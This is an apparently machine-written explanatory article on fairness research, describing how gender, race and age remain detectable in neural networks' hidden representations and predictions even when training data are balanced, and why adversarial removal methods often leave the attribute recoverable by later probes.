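# Gender and race in a model's hidden representations when the training data are balanced

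## Hidden representations, protected attributes and balanced data

A neural network trained for one task often holds information that has little to do with that task. For example, a network that recognises activities in photographs, or sorts messages into cheerful and gloomy ones, computes long lists of numbers before it produces an answer. Given only those numbers, a second program can often predict whether the person concerned is a man or a woman, or is Black or white. Gender and race are *protected attributes*, properties that a prediction should not depend on.

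Imbalanced training data can lead a network to encode gender. If most of the people cooking in the training photographs are women, gender helps predict cooking, so the network learns it. But from 2018 on, experimenters also found protected attributes in the hidden representations of networks trained on balanced data, in which every label appeared equally often with every group. In 2026, researchers were still studying why the attributes persist in these networks and whether they do any harm.

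### From photograph to prediction

ResNet-50 is a useful example, from a family of image-recognition networks that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. People in many fields still use it. *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper, lists ResNet-50's layers in a table. A photograph enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Blocks of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture, turn it into 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. Each grid roughly records where in the picture some pattern occurs and how strongly. The network averages each grid to one number, leaving 2,048 numbers for the whole photograph. A final layer computes 1,000 scores from them, one per category, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

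The layers that produce the 2,048 numbers are the *encoder*, and the list of numbers is the photograph's *hidden representation*, or embedding. The last layer is the classifier, which computes each score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers plus a constant. In symbols, the encoder turns an input x into h(x), and the classifier c turns h(x) into a prediction c(h(x)). Training adjusts both together, using examples that carry a *task label* Y, such as "cooking" or "not cooking". Nobody decides in advance what any of the 2,048 numbers should stand for.

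Text works the same way. The encoder in Elazar and Goldberg's *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) reads a tweet word by word and returns a single list of 300 numbers (according to the settings in the paper's appendix).

### Probes, chance and leakage

To find out whether a representation contains information about gender, researchers train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts gender from the representation alone. They freeze the encoder, run it on photographs of people whose gender they know, and store the list of numbers it produces for each photograph. They then train the probe on some of these lists and test it on lists it has not seen. If it does better than chance, the attribute has *leaked* into the representation. Elazar and Goldberg, who call the probe an attacker, describe an attribute as *guarded* when nobody can train a classifier that beats chance.

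A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret unless we know the proportions of the groups, because they determine the accuracy expected by chance. With equal numbers of men and women, chance is 50%. But in the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records that much of the early fairness work relies on, 67% of the people are men, so a probe that always predicts "man" is right 67% of the time without having learned anything.

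AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids this problem. Most probes give each example a score, such as how likely the person is to be a woman. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score than a randomly chosen man. Suppose three women score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two men score 0.7 and 0.3. The woman has the higher score in four of the six possible woman-man pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. A probe that has learned nothing gets 0.5 whatever the proportions of women and men, and a perfect probe gets 1.0.

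### Three things called balance

People use "balanced" for three different conditions, which causes confusion. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) distinguish them in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*. Balancing by group means having equal numbers of examples for each value of the protected attribute, Z. Balancing by class means having equal numbers for each task label, Y. Joint balancing makes Y and Z statistically independent, which neither of the other two does.

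Suppose a set of 1,000 photographs has 300 of women cooking, 100 of men cooking, 200 of women not cooking and 400 of men not cooking. The set is balanced by gender, with 500 women and 500 men, but somebody who sees only the labels and guesses "woman" for cooking and "man" otherwise is right 70% of the time. Balancing by label doesn't help either. Randomly deleting 200 of the 600 photographs without cooking leaves 400 with each label, but three quarters of the cooks are still women. Balancing by both gender and label can even make gender easier to guess. Keeping only 100 women and 300 men among the photographs without cooking leaves 400 women and 400 men, and 400 photographs with each label, but the same guessing rule is now right 75% of the time.

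What matters is the four cells. Schrouff and colleagues define the jointly balanced distribution Q, starting from the original distribution P over inputs X, labels Y and attributes Z, as

Q(X,Y,Z) = P(X,Y,Z) · P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y,Z).

The fraction is a weight for each cell: how common the cell would be if label and attribute were independent, divided by how common it actually is. Summing Q over all inputs gives Q(Y,Z) = P(Y)P(Z), so label and attribute are independent under Q. Every cell needs at least one example, because otherwise the weight would divide by zero. In practice, one can discard examples from the larger cells, duplicate examples from the smaller ones, or keep the data unchanged and apply the weights to the loss, the measure of error that training minimises.

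| Cell | Photographs | Weight | Weighted count | Cut to equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 300 | 0.67 | 200 | 100 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Women not cooking | 200 | 1.5 | 300 | 100 |
| Men not cooking | 400 | 0.75 | 300 | 100 |

The last column shows the simplest remedy, but it discards 600 photographs. Women now make up 100 of the 200 people cooking and 100 of the 200 people not cooking, so someone who sees only the label can guess gender correctly just half the time, which is chance. The cut also raises the share of cooking photographs from 40% to 50%, which the formula doesn't require. Keeping 100 women and 100 men who are cooking, and 150 of each who are not, would have followed the formula exactly and kept 100 more photographs.

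Because the weights depend only on label and attribute, the mix of photographs within each combination of the two stays the same. Joint balancing breaks the link between gender and cooking, but men and women still look as different in the balanced set as they did before.

### Why anyone would want the attribute gone

Two criteria of fairness come up throughout this literature. Write Ŷ for the model's prediction.

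- Demographic parity: Ŷ is independent of Z, so the model gives each answer equally often in both groups.
- Equalised odds: Ŷ is independent of Z among examples with the same true label Y.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the second definition, equalised odds, in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They considered demographic parity a poor definition of fairness. A lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, provided that the percentages match. A perfect predictor can also violate it. On the 1,000 photographs, a model that never makes a mistake predicts "cooking" for 60% of the women and 20% of the men, which violates demographic parity but satisfies equalised odds. On the 400 jointly balanced photographs, the same model predicts "cooking" for half of each group and satisfies both definitions, which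 is one reason joint balancing is attractive.

Withholding the attribute from the model is not enough to meet such a criterion. Hardt and colleagues call that policy "fairness through unawareness" and dismiss it, because other features can stand in for the missing one. For photographs, it is hard to see what withholding gender would mean, because gender is spread over faces, hair and clothes rather than stored in a table column that someone can delete.

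This is why cleaning the representation instead is appealing. Suppose that h(x) is independent of Z, so that the lists of 2,048 numbers have the same distribution for women as for men. Any classifier c outputs "cooking" for some set of possible lists. Because the two distributions are the same, a woman's photograph lands in that set exactly as often as a man's does. So c(h(x)), like anything else computed from h(x) alone, is also independent of Z, and nobody has to inspect c or even know what it will be used for.

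Elazar and Goldberg give a proof of this kind for demographic parity and then derive equalised odds from it, but the second step fails. Equalised odds requires the representation to be independent of the attribute *within* each task label, not only across the whole dataset. For example, a representation could consist of a single number that is 1 for women cooking and men not cooking, and 0 for everybody else. On the 400 balanced photographs, it equals 1 for half the women and half the men, so by itself it contains no information about gender. However, gender can be determined with certainty from the number and the true label together. A model that used this number as its prediction would satisfy demographic parity while getting every woman right and every man wrong.

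The argument also has no converse. A representation can contain gender and feed a classifier that ignores it.

### Fair representations up to 2017

Work on cleaning representations took shape with Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*. They envisaged an impartial party, such as a regulator, converting everyone's records into sanitised representations, which companies could then use to build whatever classifiers they liked. Their method replaces each person's record with a set of probabilities, one for each of several prototypes (typical points in the data), with higher probabilities for nearer prototypes. Training places the prototypes to keep three quantities small at once: the error in reconstructing the original record, the error in predicting the task label, and the difference between the two groups' average probabilities.

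On Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 and the attribute is gender, the average probabilities of the two groups differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype. Zemel and colleagues also trained a predictor to recover the attribute from the representations, in effect an early probe. On all three of their datasets, its accuracy was significantly closer to chance (0.5) than that of a predictor trained on the raw data. They concluded that the attribute had been "essentially forgotten". When they reused the representations for a different task, predicting age, accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the gap between predictions for men and women fell by more than 97%.

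Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the prototypes with a neural encoder and the comparison of averages with an *adversary*, a second network trained alongside the encoder to predict the attribute from the representation. Training alternates between updating the adversary to predict the attribute better and updating the encoder to make the adversary fail. Giving everybody the same representation would be enough to make it fail, so the encoder is also trained to keep the task label predictable and, optionally, to allow a decoder to reconstruct the input. On Adult, and on hospital records with race as the attribute, this gave better trade-offs between accuracy and demographic parity than the prototype method over most of the range tested.

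The method rests on a theorem that the gap between the groups in their rates of positive decisions cannot exceed the gap that the best possible adversary would find, since the decision classifier is itself a candidate adversary. This guarantee requires the best adversary, and training may produce a weaker one. Edwards and Storkey acknowledged that finding the best adversary at every step is unrealistic and that adversarial training is unstable. They also used the method to remove printed text from photographs of faces, and listed removing gender from a face as a harder problem for later.

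In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) tested representations with two probes, a linear one and a random forest (a nonlinear classifier that combines many decision trees). On the Adult dataset, the random forest recovered the protected attribute from representations made by the method of Zemel and colleagues. Louizos and colleagues pointed out that comparing averages can miss large differences between groups. Suppose a prototype's probability is always 0.5 in one group, while in the other it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. The averages are equal, but any single value reveals the group. Their method instead penalised differences between the groups in the whole distribution of the representation, and on Adult it removed the attribute better than Zemel and colleagues' method.

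The warning therefore seemed a reason to develop better methods, and these kept appearing. *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) showed that uncertainty about the unwanted factor is as high as possible when the encoder and adversary reach equilibrium. It reported invariant representations in fair classification, translation-like tasks and image tasks. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied the adversary's training data. An adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women had a much stronger and steadier effect than one trained on a random sample, and in most cases 500 examples were enough to make a clear difference. The labels in that sample also mattered, since training the adversary on both high and low earners pushes the model towards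 demographic parity, while training it only on high earners pushes the model towards equal treatment of high earners.

By 2017, adversarial training seemed able to produce a representation without gender or race, and balanced data seemed to offer an easier way to do the same. Beutel and colleagues described skewed data as a commonly understood source of bias, which naturally suggests that a network trained without the skew would not keep the attribute. On the 400 balanced photographs, gender predicts cooking no better than chance, so an encoder gains nothing directly by using some of its 2,048 numbers to represent gender. It also loses nothing, as long as it has enough numbers left for the task. The early experiments could not show whether an encoder trained on balanced data would keep the attribute, because in all three datasets that Louizos and colleagues took over from Zemel and colleagues,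 the attribute was strongly correlated with the label.

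## Text encoders trained on balanced tweets, 2018

To test whether an encoder trained on balanced data keeps a protected attribute, Elazar and Goldberg trained text encoders on jointly balanced tweets and probed them for the author's race, gender or age. The probes beat chance every time. They then tried to remove the attributes with an adversary. The removal looked complete, but a new probe trained on the resulting representations could still detect the attributes.

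### Tweets, tasks and labels

The researchers would have preferred data on hiring, credit or insurance decisions, but knew of no public dataset that combined such decisions with text and protected attributes. They used Twitter, which offered plenty of text and two tasks that needed no human labelling. In the sentiment task, they deleted the emoji from each tweet, and the model predicted whether the emoji had been cheerful or gloomy. In the mention task, they deleted the user names, and the model predicted whether the tweet had addressed another user. Neither task is inherently connected with race, gender or age.

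The race labels came from a corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built to study African-American English (*Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, 2016). They started with tweets from 2013 that carried map coordinates. They looked up the census block group each tweet came from (typically 600 to 3,000 residents) and averaged the racial make-up of those areas over each user's tweets. After filtering, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. They then fitted a statistical model that learns a vocabulary for each of four demographic categories and estimates how much of a tweet's wording comes from each. The model's initial estimate is based on the neighbourhood, but the words can override it. For example, the spelling "sholl" (for "sure") was about 1,800 times more probable under the African-American vocabulary than under the others.

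Elazar and Goldberg took tweets from this corpus that had a confidence above 80%. They used African-American English as a stand-in for non-Hispanic Black authors and Standard American English for non-Hispanic white authors. This gave them 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing.

The gender and age labels came from PAN16, a dataset made for a 2016 competition to guess facts about authors from their writing. It covers 436 Twitter users, with up to 1,000 tweets each. Its compilers looked up the users' LinkedIn profiles and judged gender from name and photograph, leaving out unclear cases. They worked out age from a birth date or the year someone started a degree. Elazar and Goldberg split age into 18–34 and 35 or over, and used 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing.

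The encoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which updates a list of numbers with each word. The list after the last word is the hidden representation, and a small classifier with one hidden layer predicted the task label from it. In the main experiments, all four combinations of task label and group were equally common, so random guessing would get either the label or the group right half the time.

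### What the balanced encoders kept

| Task | Attribute | Network trained to predict the attribute | Probe, balanced training | Probe, 80/20 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 83.9% | 64.5% | 73.5% |
| Mention | Race | 83.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |
| Mention | Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 64.0% |
| Mention | Age | 64.8% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

The third column shows how accurately the same kind of network predicts the attribute when trained only for that task, which gives a rough ceiling for the probes. For gender, the ceiling is 17.7 points above chance, and the probe on the balanced mention encoder reached 10.1 points above chance. Across the four rows, probes on encoders that were never given labels for race, gender or age reached between two fifths and two thirds of the above-chance accuracy of direct training.

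For the last column, Elazar and Goldberg skewed the training data so that one group wrote 80% of the tweets with one task label and 20% of those with the other. Leakage was higher than with balanced data in every row. The race probe's accuracy rose by nine points when the task was sentiment but by only 2.3 points when it was mentions, and the age probe's accuracy barely changed. So the correlation between label and group accounts for some of the leakage, but only a small part for most pairs of task and attribute.

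The researchers trained and tested the probe on balanced tweets even when the encoder had been trained on skewed ones. Suppose men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and women 80% of the negative ones, and an encoder stored only sentiment, perfectly. A probe trained and tested on those tweets could guess "man" for every positive tweet and "woman" for every negative one and be right 80% of the time, even though the representation contains no information about gender beyond what can be inferred from sentiment. On balanced tweets the same rule is right half the time, so a probe that beats chance on them must be using something other than the task label.

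Elazar and Goldberg also probed DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a sentence. Probes recovered race with 84.7% accuracy, gender with 67.2% and age with 67.1%, about as well as networks trained only to predict those attributes. DeepMoji's training data were not balanced, and different groups use different emojis, so the leakage could simply reflect that correlation. When they presented the work, Elazar and Goldberg gave this as their reason for building the balanced datasets.

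### Dialect and the 436 authors

The race result is weakened by its labels, which Blodgett and colleagues' model computed partly from the words of the tweets, so an encoder that tracks dialect words also tracks the label. Elazar and Goldberg acknowledged that this makes the corpus an extreme case, in which language predicts the attribute unusually well. Blodgett and colleagues called their neighbourhood figures a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics, and pointed out that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all its speakers are African-American. Strictly, then, the 64.5% measures how well a probe detects dialect rather than race, and it doesn't cover Black authors who write in Standard American English. Dialect may still deserve protection in its own right, since Blodgett and colleagues found that existing software for identifying languages and parsing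 sentences did worse on the African-American tweets.

The gender and age labels don't have this problem, because they came from people's profiles. But they cover only 436 authors, so a probe can pick up the habits and interests of particular individuals who happen to be women or over 35. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, followed this up in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the gender and age experiments and set aside 10,000 PAN16 tweets whose authors did not appear in the training data. They also gathered test data from elsewhere, including 49,600 new tweets by 100 other users, which they collected and labelled the way PAN16's compilers had.

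On held-out PAN16 tweets, probes on the encoder trained without an adversary reached 67.9% for age and 56.8% for gender. On tweets by the 100 new users, the gender probe reached 50.9%. On blogs, hotel reviews and other social media, both probes were within about one point of chance. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the probes had detected correlations specific to one data sample, which would not bias the model's decisions about people outside that sample.

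This is a serious objection to the gender and age figures. The hotel reviews count for less than the new tweets, because an encoder trained on tweets may represent reviews badly whatever it has learned about gender. But the leakage also nearly vanished on the new tweets, which are the same kind of text as the training data. Memorising individual authors can't be the whole explanation, because the probes still beat chance on PAN16 authors they had never seen. Barrett and colleagues did not test race. The race corpus draws on far more users, and the signal held up on a large set of fresh tweets from the same corpus. The leakage best established in these experiments is therefore that of race, the attribute whose labels are most entangled with the text.

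### Training against an adversary

To remove the attributes, Elazar and Goldberg used a method from Ganin and Lempitsky's *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). Ganin and Lempitsky wanted networks trained on one kind of image, such as computer-generated pictures, to work on another, such as real photographs, so they made the two kinds indistinguishable in the hidden representation. Elazar and Goldberg applied the method to race, gender or age instead of the kind of image.

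As in Edwards and Storkey's method, encoder and adversary work against each other. Write L for the loss, h for the encoder, c for the task classifier and adv for the adversary:

- the adversary's parameters minimise L(adv(h(x)), z);
- the encoder's and classifier's parameters minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ · L(adv(h(x)), z).

The minus sign rewards the encoder for the adversary's errors, and the number λ sets how much they count compared with the task.

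In each training step, the encoder turns a batch of tweets into representations, the classifier predicts the task labels from them, and the adversary predicts the protected attribute. Backpropagation then uses the two losses to compute a correction to each parameter that would reduce the loss. A *gradient-reversal layer* sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes representations forward unchanged, but multiplies the adversary's corrections by −λ before they reach the encoder, so they push the encoder to increase the adversary's loss while the adversary is still trained to reduce it. Ganin and Lempitsky's method lets a standard training program update the encoder and the adversary in a single pass instead of alternating between them.

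In the sentiment and race experiment, with λ at 1, the adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there for the rest of training. Sentiment accuracy fell from 67.4% to 64.7%, which seems a small loss if the encoder no longer represents race. The evaluation could have ended there. Elazar and Goldberg noted that a paper on private representations of text, published the same year by Li, Baldwin and Cohn, had reported only the adversary's accuracy.

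Elazar and Goldberg instead froze the encoder after 50 passes through the data, when the adversary stood at 49.0%, and trained a fresh probe. It had the same design as the adversary and learned from the same tweets. It reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%. For the mention encoders the fresh probes got 63.1% for race, 58.5% for gender and 57.3% for age, with the adversaries again near 50%. Adversarial training had removed more than half of the race signal from the sentiment encoder, but only 1.6 of the 10.1 points of gender leakage from the mention encoder. (In Barrett and colleagues' repetition, adversarial training left the probes at 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age on the PAN16 tweets they had set aside, so there the remainder was smaller, though still significant.)

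One possible explanation was that the encoder and adversary had overfit, removing the attributes completely from the representations of the training tweets but not from those of other tweets. Elazar and Goldberg checked this by training probes on 90% of the training tweets and testing them on the remaining 10%. Overfitting of this kind would have put the probes' accuracy near 50%. It was between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the attributes were still present in the representations of tweets the adversary had trained on.

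Elazar and Goldberg also repeated the adversarial training ten times from different random starting points and picked out the tweets that at least nine of the ten probes labelled correctly. These included "Naw im cool" from one group and "I want to be tan again" from the other. The words in such tweets were significantly rarer in the training data than the words in tweets on which the probes split evenly. Elazar and Goldberg suspected that rare words get too few updates for the adversary to remove the information they carry. But when they combined the word table of a leaky encoder with the LSTM of a cleaned one, a probe scored 59.3%, compared with 67.8% for a cleaned word table and a leaky LSTM. Most of the leakage therefore came from how the network combined words, so the rarity of individual words can explain only part of it.

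### Why a failing adversary is weak evidence

Edwards and Storkey had already conceded that finding the best adversary at every step is unrealistic, because the encoder keeps changing in the direction that makes the current adversary fail.

Suppose one of the 300 numbers in the representation is usually positive for Black authors and negative for white authors, and the adversary has learned to use it. The encoder can make the adversary fail by shrinking that number to zero, which removes the information, or by flipping its sign. After a flip, the adversary's rule is wrong for most tweets, and by the time further training has corrected it, the encoder may have flipped the sign back. The adversary's accuracy swings around 50%, while the number separates the two groups as well as before. A probe trained afterwards can learn which sign goes with which group, because the encoder no longer changes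 and the probe can make as many passes through the data as it needs.

The point can be put exactly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, compare the true *mutual information* between a representation H and an attribute Z, which is the amount by which knowing H reduces uncertainty about Z, with the amount that an adversary's predictions account for:

I(H;Z) − I_adv(H;Z) = E[ KL( P(Z|H) ‖ P_adv(Z|H) ) ] ≥ 0

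The right-hand side is the average mismatch between the true probabilities of each group, given the representation, and the probabilities the adversary assigns. This mismatch, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so an adversary's estimate is a lower bound on the true value. With two groups of equal size, an adversary that assigns each group a probability of 50% for every tweet gives an estimate of zero, but the true value could be as high as one bit, enough to identify every author's group with certainty.

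The same formula applies to the probe trained afterwards. If the probe succeeds, that proves leakage, but leakage is still possible if it fails. The probe is a better test only because it usually comes closer to the best possible predictor.

Chen and colleagues also measured the gap for six adversarial methods, using motion-sensor recordings of people doing everyday activities. The methods alter the recordings to hide the person's gender and identity while keeping the activity recognisable. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means the accuracy without protection, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18 for gender. New classifiers, trained after the protection was fixed, scored between 56 and 66. For one method, the adversary scored 0.0 and the new classifier 64.2. As in the tweet experiments seven years earlier, the adversaries' low scores made the protection look more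 effective than it was, and this time the gap was wider.

### Stronger adversaries

In case the adversary was too weak, Elazar and Goldberg tried larger adversaries (up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300), higher values of λ, and *ensembles*, in which several adversaries with different random starting points are trained against the same encoder. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the balanced data, with task accuracy in brackets. For size and λ, it shows only the setting with the least leakage.

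| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender (mention) | Age (mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% (67.4%) | 60.1% (77.5%) | 59.4% (74.7%) |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% (64.7%) | 58.5% (75.6%) | 57.3% (72.5%) |
| One, larger | 56.2% (63.9%) | 55.4% (75.7%) | 54.3% (71.4%) |
| One, λ above 1 | 57.3% (64.2%) | 54.9% (75.6%) | 53.2% (69.0%) |
| Five | 54.8% (63.8%) | 54.1% (74.3%) | 55.7% (70.1%) |

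Some of these settings improved the results, but none was best throughout and none reduced the probe to chance. The best adversary size was 8,000 units for gender and 500 for age, and for race no larger adversary beat the original. With λ at 5, the sentiment classifier never rose above 50%, and with ten adversaries the main task could not be trained at all. On the skewed data, adding adversaries had an erratic effect. One adversary cut the race probe's accuracy from 73.5% to 60.6%, two left it at 70.8%, and five brought it down to 58.6%.

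Larger ensembles can work on other problems. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) used up to 20 adversaries on a task in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. The unwanted information was clues in the second sentence that give away the answer by themselves. More adversaries removed more of this information, and longer representations needed more adversaries (five for 256 numbers, 20 for 2,048). An independent classifier could still reach 58% accuracy afterwards.

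Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, thought that ensembles of adversaries fell short because adversaries that differ only in their random starting points tend to learn the same thing, so using five adds little over using one. They added a penalty that grows when two adversaries' hidden layers overlap, which pushes each adversary to find the attribute in a different way. They tested three such adversaries on the dialect tweets, skewed 80/20, with a frozen DeepMoji encoder followed by two trainable layers.

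Adversarial training made the model fairer by some measures. Without an adversary, the model's rate of correctly recognising one of the two sentiments differed by 31.8 points between the two dialects. An ordinary ensemble of adversaries cut the gap to 12.0 points and the diverse one to 8.4, and sentiment accuracy rose slightly. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting race from the model's output fell from 70.1% to 61.1%. But the last hidden layer revealed race almost as well as before, with a linear probe recovering it 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% without an adversary. A method that projects race out of finished representations reduced this to 66.6%, but lost sentiment accuracy. Han and colleagues attributed the race information that remained after adversarial training partly to the frozen encoder, and argued that the pre-trained network would itself need adversarial training to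 have any chance of an unbiased representation.

*BLIND* (2022), a paper on reducing bias without demographic labels, reports that its researchers tried adversarial training early on but gave up after finding it "highly unstable and impractical". They compared their method with later removal techniques instead.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, covering eight methods and six datasets. They replaced the usual hand-picked probe with automated machine learning, software that searches many kinds of classifier and their settings for the one that predicts best. Encoders trained with gradient reversal still leaked the attribute at many or all values of the trade-off weight. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the gradient-reversal model's decisions were fair, but its representations still contained the attribute.

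Cerrato and colleagues offer a more fundamental explanation than weak adversaries for why the attribute remains in the representation. If every layer of a network turns different inputs into different outputs, the network loses no information, because the input could in principle be reconstructed from the representation, and the attribute along with it. Training can then only make the attribute harder to find. Their theorem assumes numbers of unlimited precision and activation functions that never merge two values. Real computers round numbers, and the common ReLU function, which turns every negative number into zero, can discard information. But when Cerrato and colleagues tried a ReLU version of the gradient-reversal model, it didn't consistently remove the attribute either. Methods that add randomness or round the representation heavily did bring the automated probes' performance close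 to chance at strong settings.

In September 2026, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues similarly found in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information. The method that worked best in their tests matches the groups' distributions directly, without an adversary. On five tabular datasets, it reduced the strongest probe's AUROC to between 0.52 and 0.58. On chest X-rays, it reduced the AUROC from 0.98 on the untreated network to between 0.62 and 0.64.

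## Image classifiers trained on balanced photographs, 2018 to 2019

People who use a model normally see only its predictions, not the hidden representations that Elazar and Goldberg probed. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how much image classifiers' predictions reveal about the gender of the people in the photographs. Balancing the training data made the true labels nearly useless for guessing gender. But gender could still be guessed more accurately from the classifiers' predictions than from equally accurate predictions with random errors, by about ten points on one dataset and about twenty on another. The gaps were just as large without balancing.

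### From counting to guessing

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that models can exaggerate the skew in their training data. In imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities, women were 67% of the people cooking in the training set but 84% in the model's predictions. On average, the gender skew grew by 5.0 percentage points for the activities in imSitu and by 3.6 points for the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Zhao and colleagues called this growth *bias amplification* and measured it by counting how often a model predicts an activity together with a gender. This measure works only for models that predict gender.

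Most classifiers have no output for gender, so Wang and colleagues replaced the counting with probes, an idea they took from Elazar and Goldberg. They defined three quantities:

- *Dataset leakage*, λ_D, is the share of unseen photographs for which a probe guesses the person's gender correctly from the true task labels alone.
- *Model leakage*, λ_M(a), is the same share for a probe that sees the outputs of a model with performance a.
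- *Bias amplification* is Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a), where λ_D(a) is the dataset leakage after random errors have lowered the accuracy of the true labels to a.

The random errors make the comparison fair. In the earlier example, 300 women and 100 men are cooking, and 100 women and 300 men are not. Guessing "woman" for cooking and "man" otherwise is right 75% of the time. If a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the label "cooking" applies to 260 women and 140 men, and the same rule is right only 65% of the time, because the errors weaken the link between the label and gender.

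A model can also get a fifth of the photographs wrong in a way that follows the stereotype, by labelling all 100 women who are not cooking as cooking and 60 of the men who are cooking as not cooking. Gender can then be guessed correctly from its predictions 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the corrupted labels, so its bias amplification is 30 points. Comparing it with the uncorrupted labels, where the figure is 75%, would have given only 20.

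On imSitu, the correction raises the measured amplification from 8.7 points to 20.5. Wang and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that the model finds. The model's F1 was 40.1%. Probes guessed gender correctly from the model's outputs 76.9% of the time, from the true labels 68.3% of the time, and from true labels corrupted to an F1 of 40.1% 56.5% of the time.

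### Balancing COCO and imSitu

COCO's annotators marked 80 kinds of object, and a photograph can contain several of them. Wang and colleagues left out the category "person" and kept only photographs with people in them. Each imSitu photograph is labeled with one activity and the roles in it, such as who is performing the activity. Wang and colleagues assigned gender labels using Zhao and colleagues' procedure. For COCO, they searched each photograph's five captions for "man" or "woman" and dropped photographs whose captions mentioned both. For imSitu, they used the noun that annotators had chosen for the person performing the activity.

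The classifier was a ResNet-50 that had already learned to recognise objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Wang and colleagues replaced its last layer, trained the new layer, and then trained the whole network further. The probes were small neural networks with four layers, trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

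To balance the data, they limited how far the numbers of men and women could differ for any label y:

1/α < (men with label y) / (women with label y) < α

With α = 2, for example, neither gender appears more than twice as often as the other with any label. Balancing imSitu only requires discarding photographs of the more frequent gender for each activity. COCO is harder to balance, because a photograph of a woman with a fork, a cup and a cake counts towards three objects, and removing it to balance one can unbalance another. Wang and colleagues removed photographs one object at a time, repeating the process until every object met the limit. The most even set they could find had a ratio of 1.08, which they report as α = 1.

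| Training set | Men / women | λ_D | λ_M | λ_D at the model's F1 | Δ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, all | 16,225 / 6,601 | 67.7% | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 | 53.8% |
| COCO, α = 3 | 10,876 / 6,598 | 62.0% | 67.8% | 57.5% | 10.3 | 52.6% |
| COCO, α = 2 | 8,885 / 6,588 | 56.8% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.7 | 52.0% |
| COCO, α = 1 | 3,078 / 3,078 | 53.2% | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 | 42.9% |
| imSitu, all | 14,199 / 10,102 | 68.3% | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 | 40.1% |
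| imSitu, α = 3 | 11,613 / 9,530 | 68.1% | 75.8% | 56.0% | 19.8 | 37.6% |
| imSitu, α = 2 | 10,265 / 8,884 | 68.2% | 75.5% | 55.7% | 19.7 | 36.4% |
| imSitu, α = 1 | 7,342 / 7,342 | 54.0% | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 | 33.9% |

On COCO, balancing cut dataset leakage from 67.7% to 53.2%. Model leakage fell by about seven points, so the balanced model revealed less about gender. But the leakage expected from random errors fell by about as much, and Δ, the difference between the two, rose slightly from 9.9 to 10.4. On imSitu, model leakage fell by only two points and Δ rose from 20.5 to 21.6. Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were relying on unlabeled things in the photographs that appear more often with one gender, such as children. Later experiments tested this guess.

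The table's figure of 68.2% for dataset leakage on imSitu with α = 2 looks odd. If neither gender appears more than twice as often as the other for any activity, guessing gender from the activity can succeed at most about two thirds of the time. The figure is probably higher because Wang and colleagues evaluated everything on the original, unbalanced test photographs. This lack of balance should matter less for α = 1, because a probe trained on equal numbers of men and women for each activity has no link between activity and gender to learn.

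The choice of probe made little difference. Wang and colleagues varied the probe from one to four layers and cut its training data to a quarter, and the estimate of model leakage on the full COCO set stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%. As with any probe, these figures are lower bounds on the leakage.

### Hiding people and training against an adversary

Another option, when balancing the photographs doesn't help, is to hide the people in them. Wang and colleagues blacked out faces, blurred or blacked out whole people along their outlines, and blacked out the rectangular boxes around them. They compared these methods with adversarial training, which the tweet experiments also used, and tried attaching the adversary at three different places.

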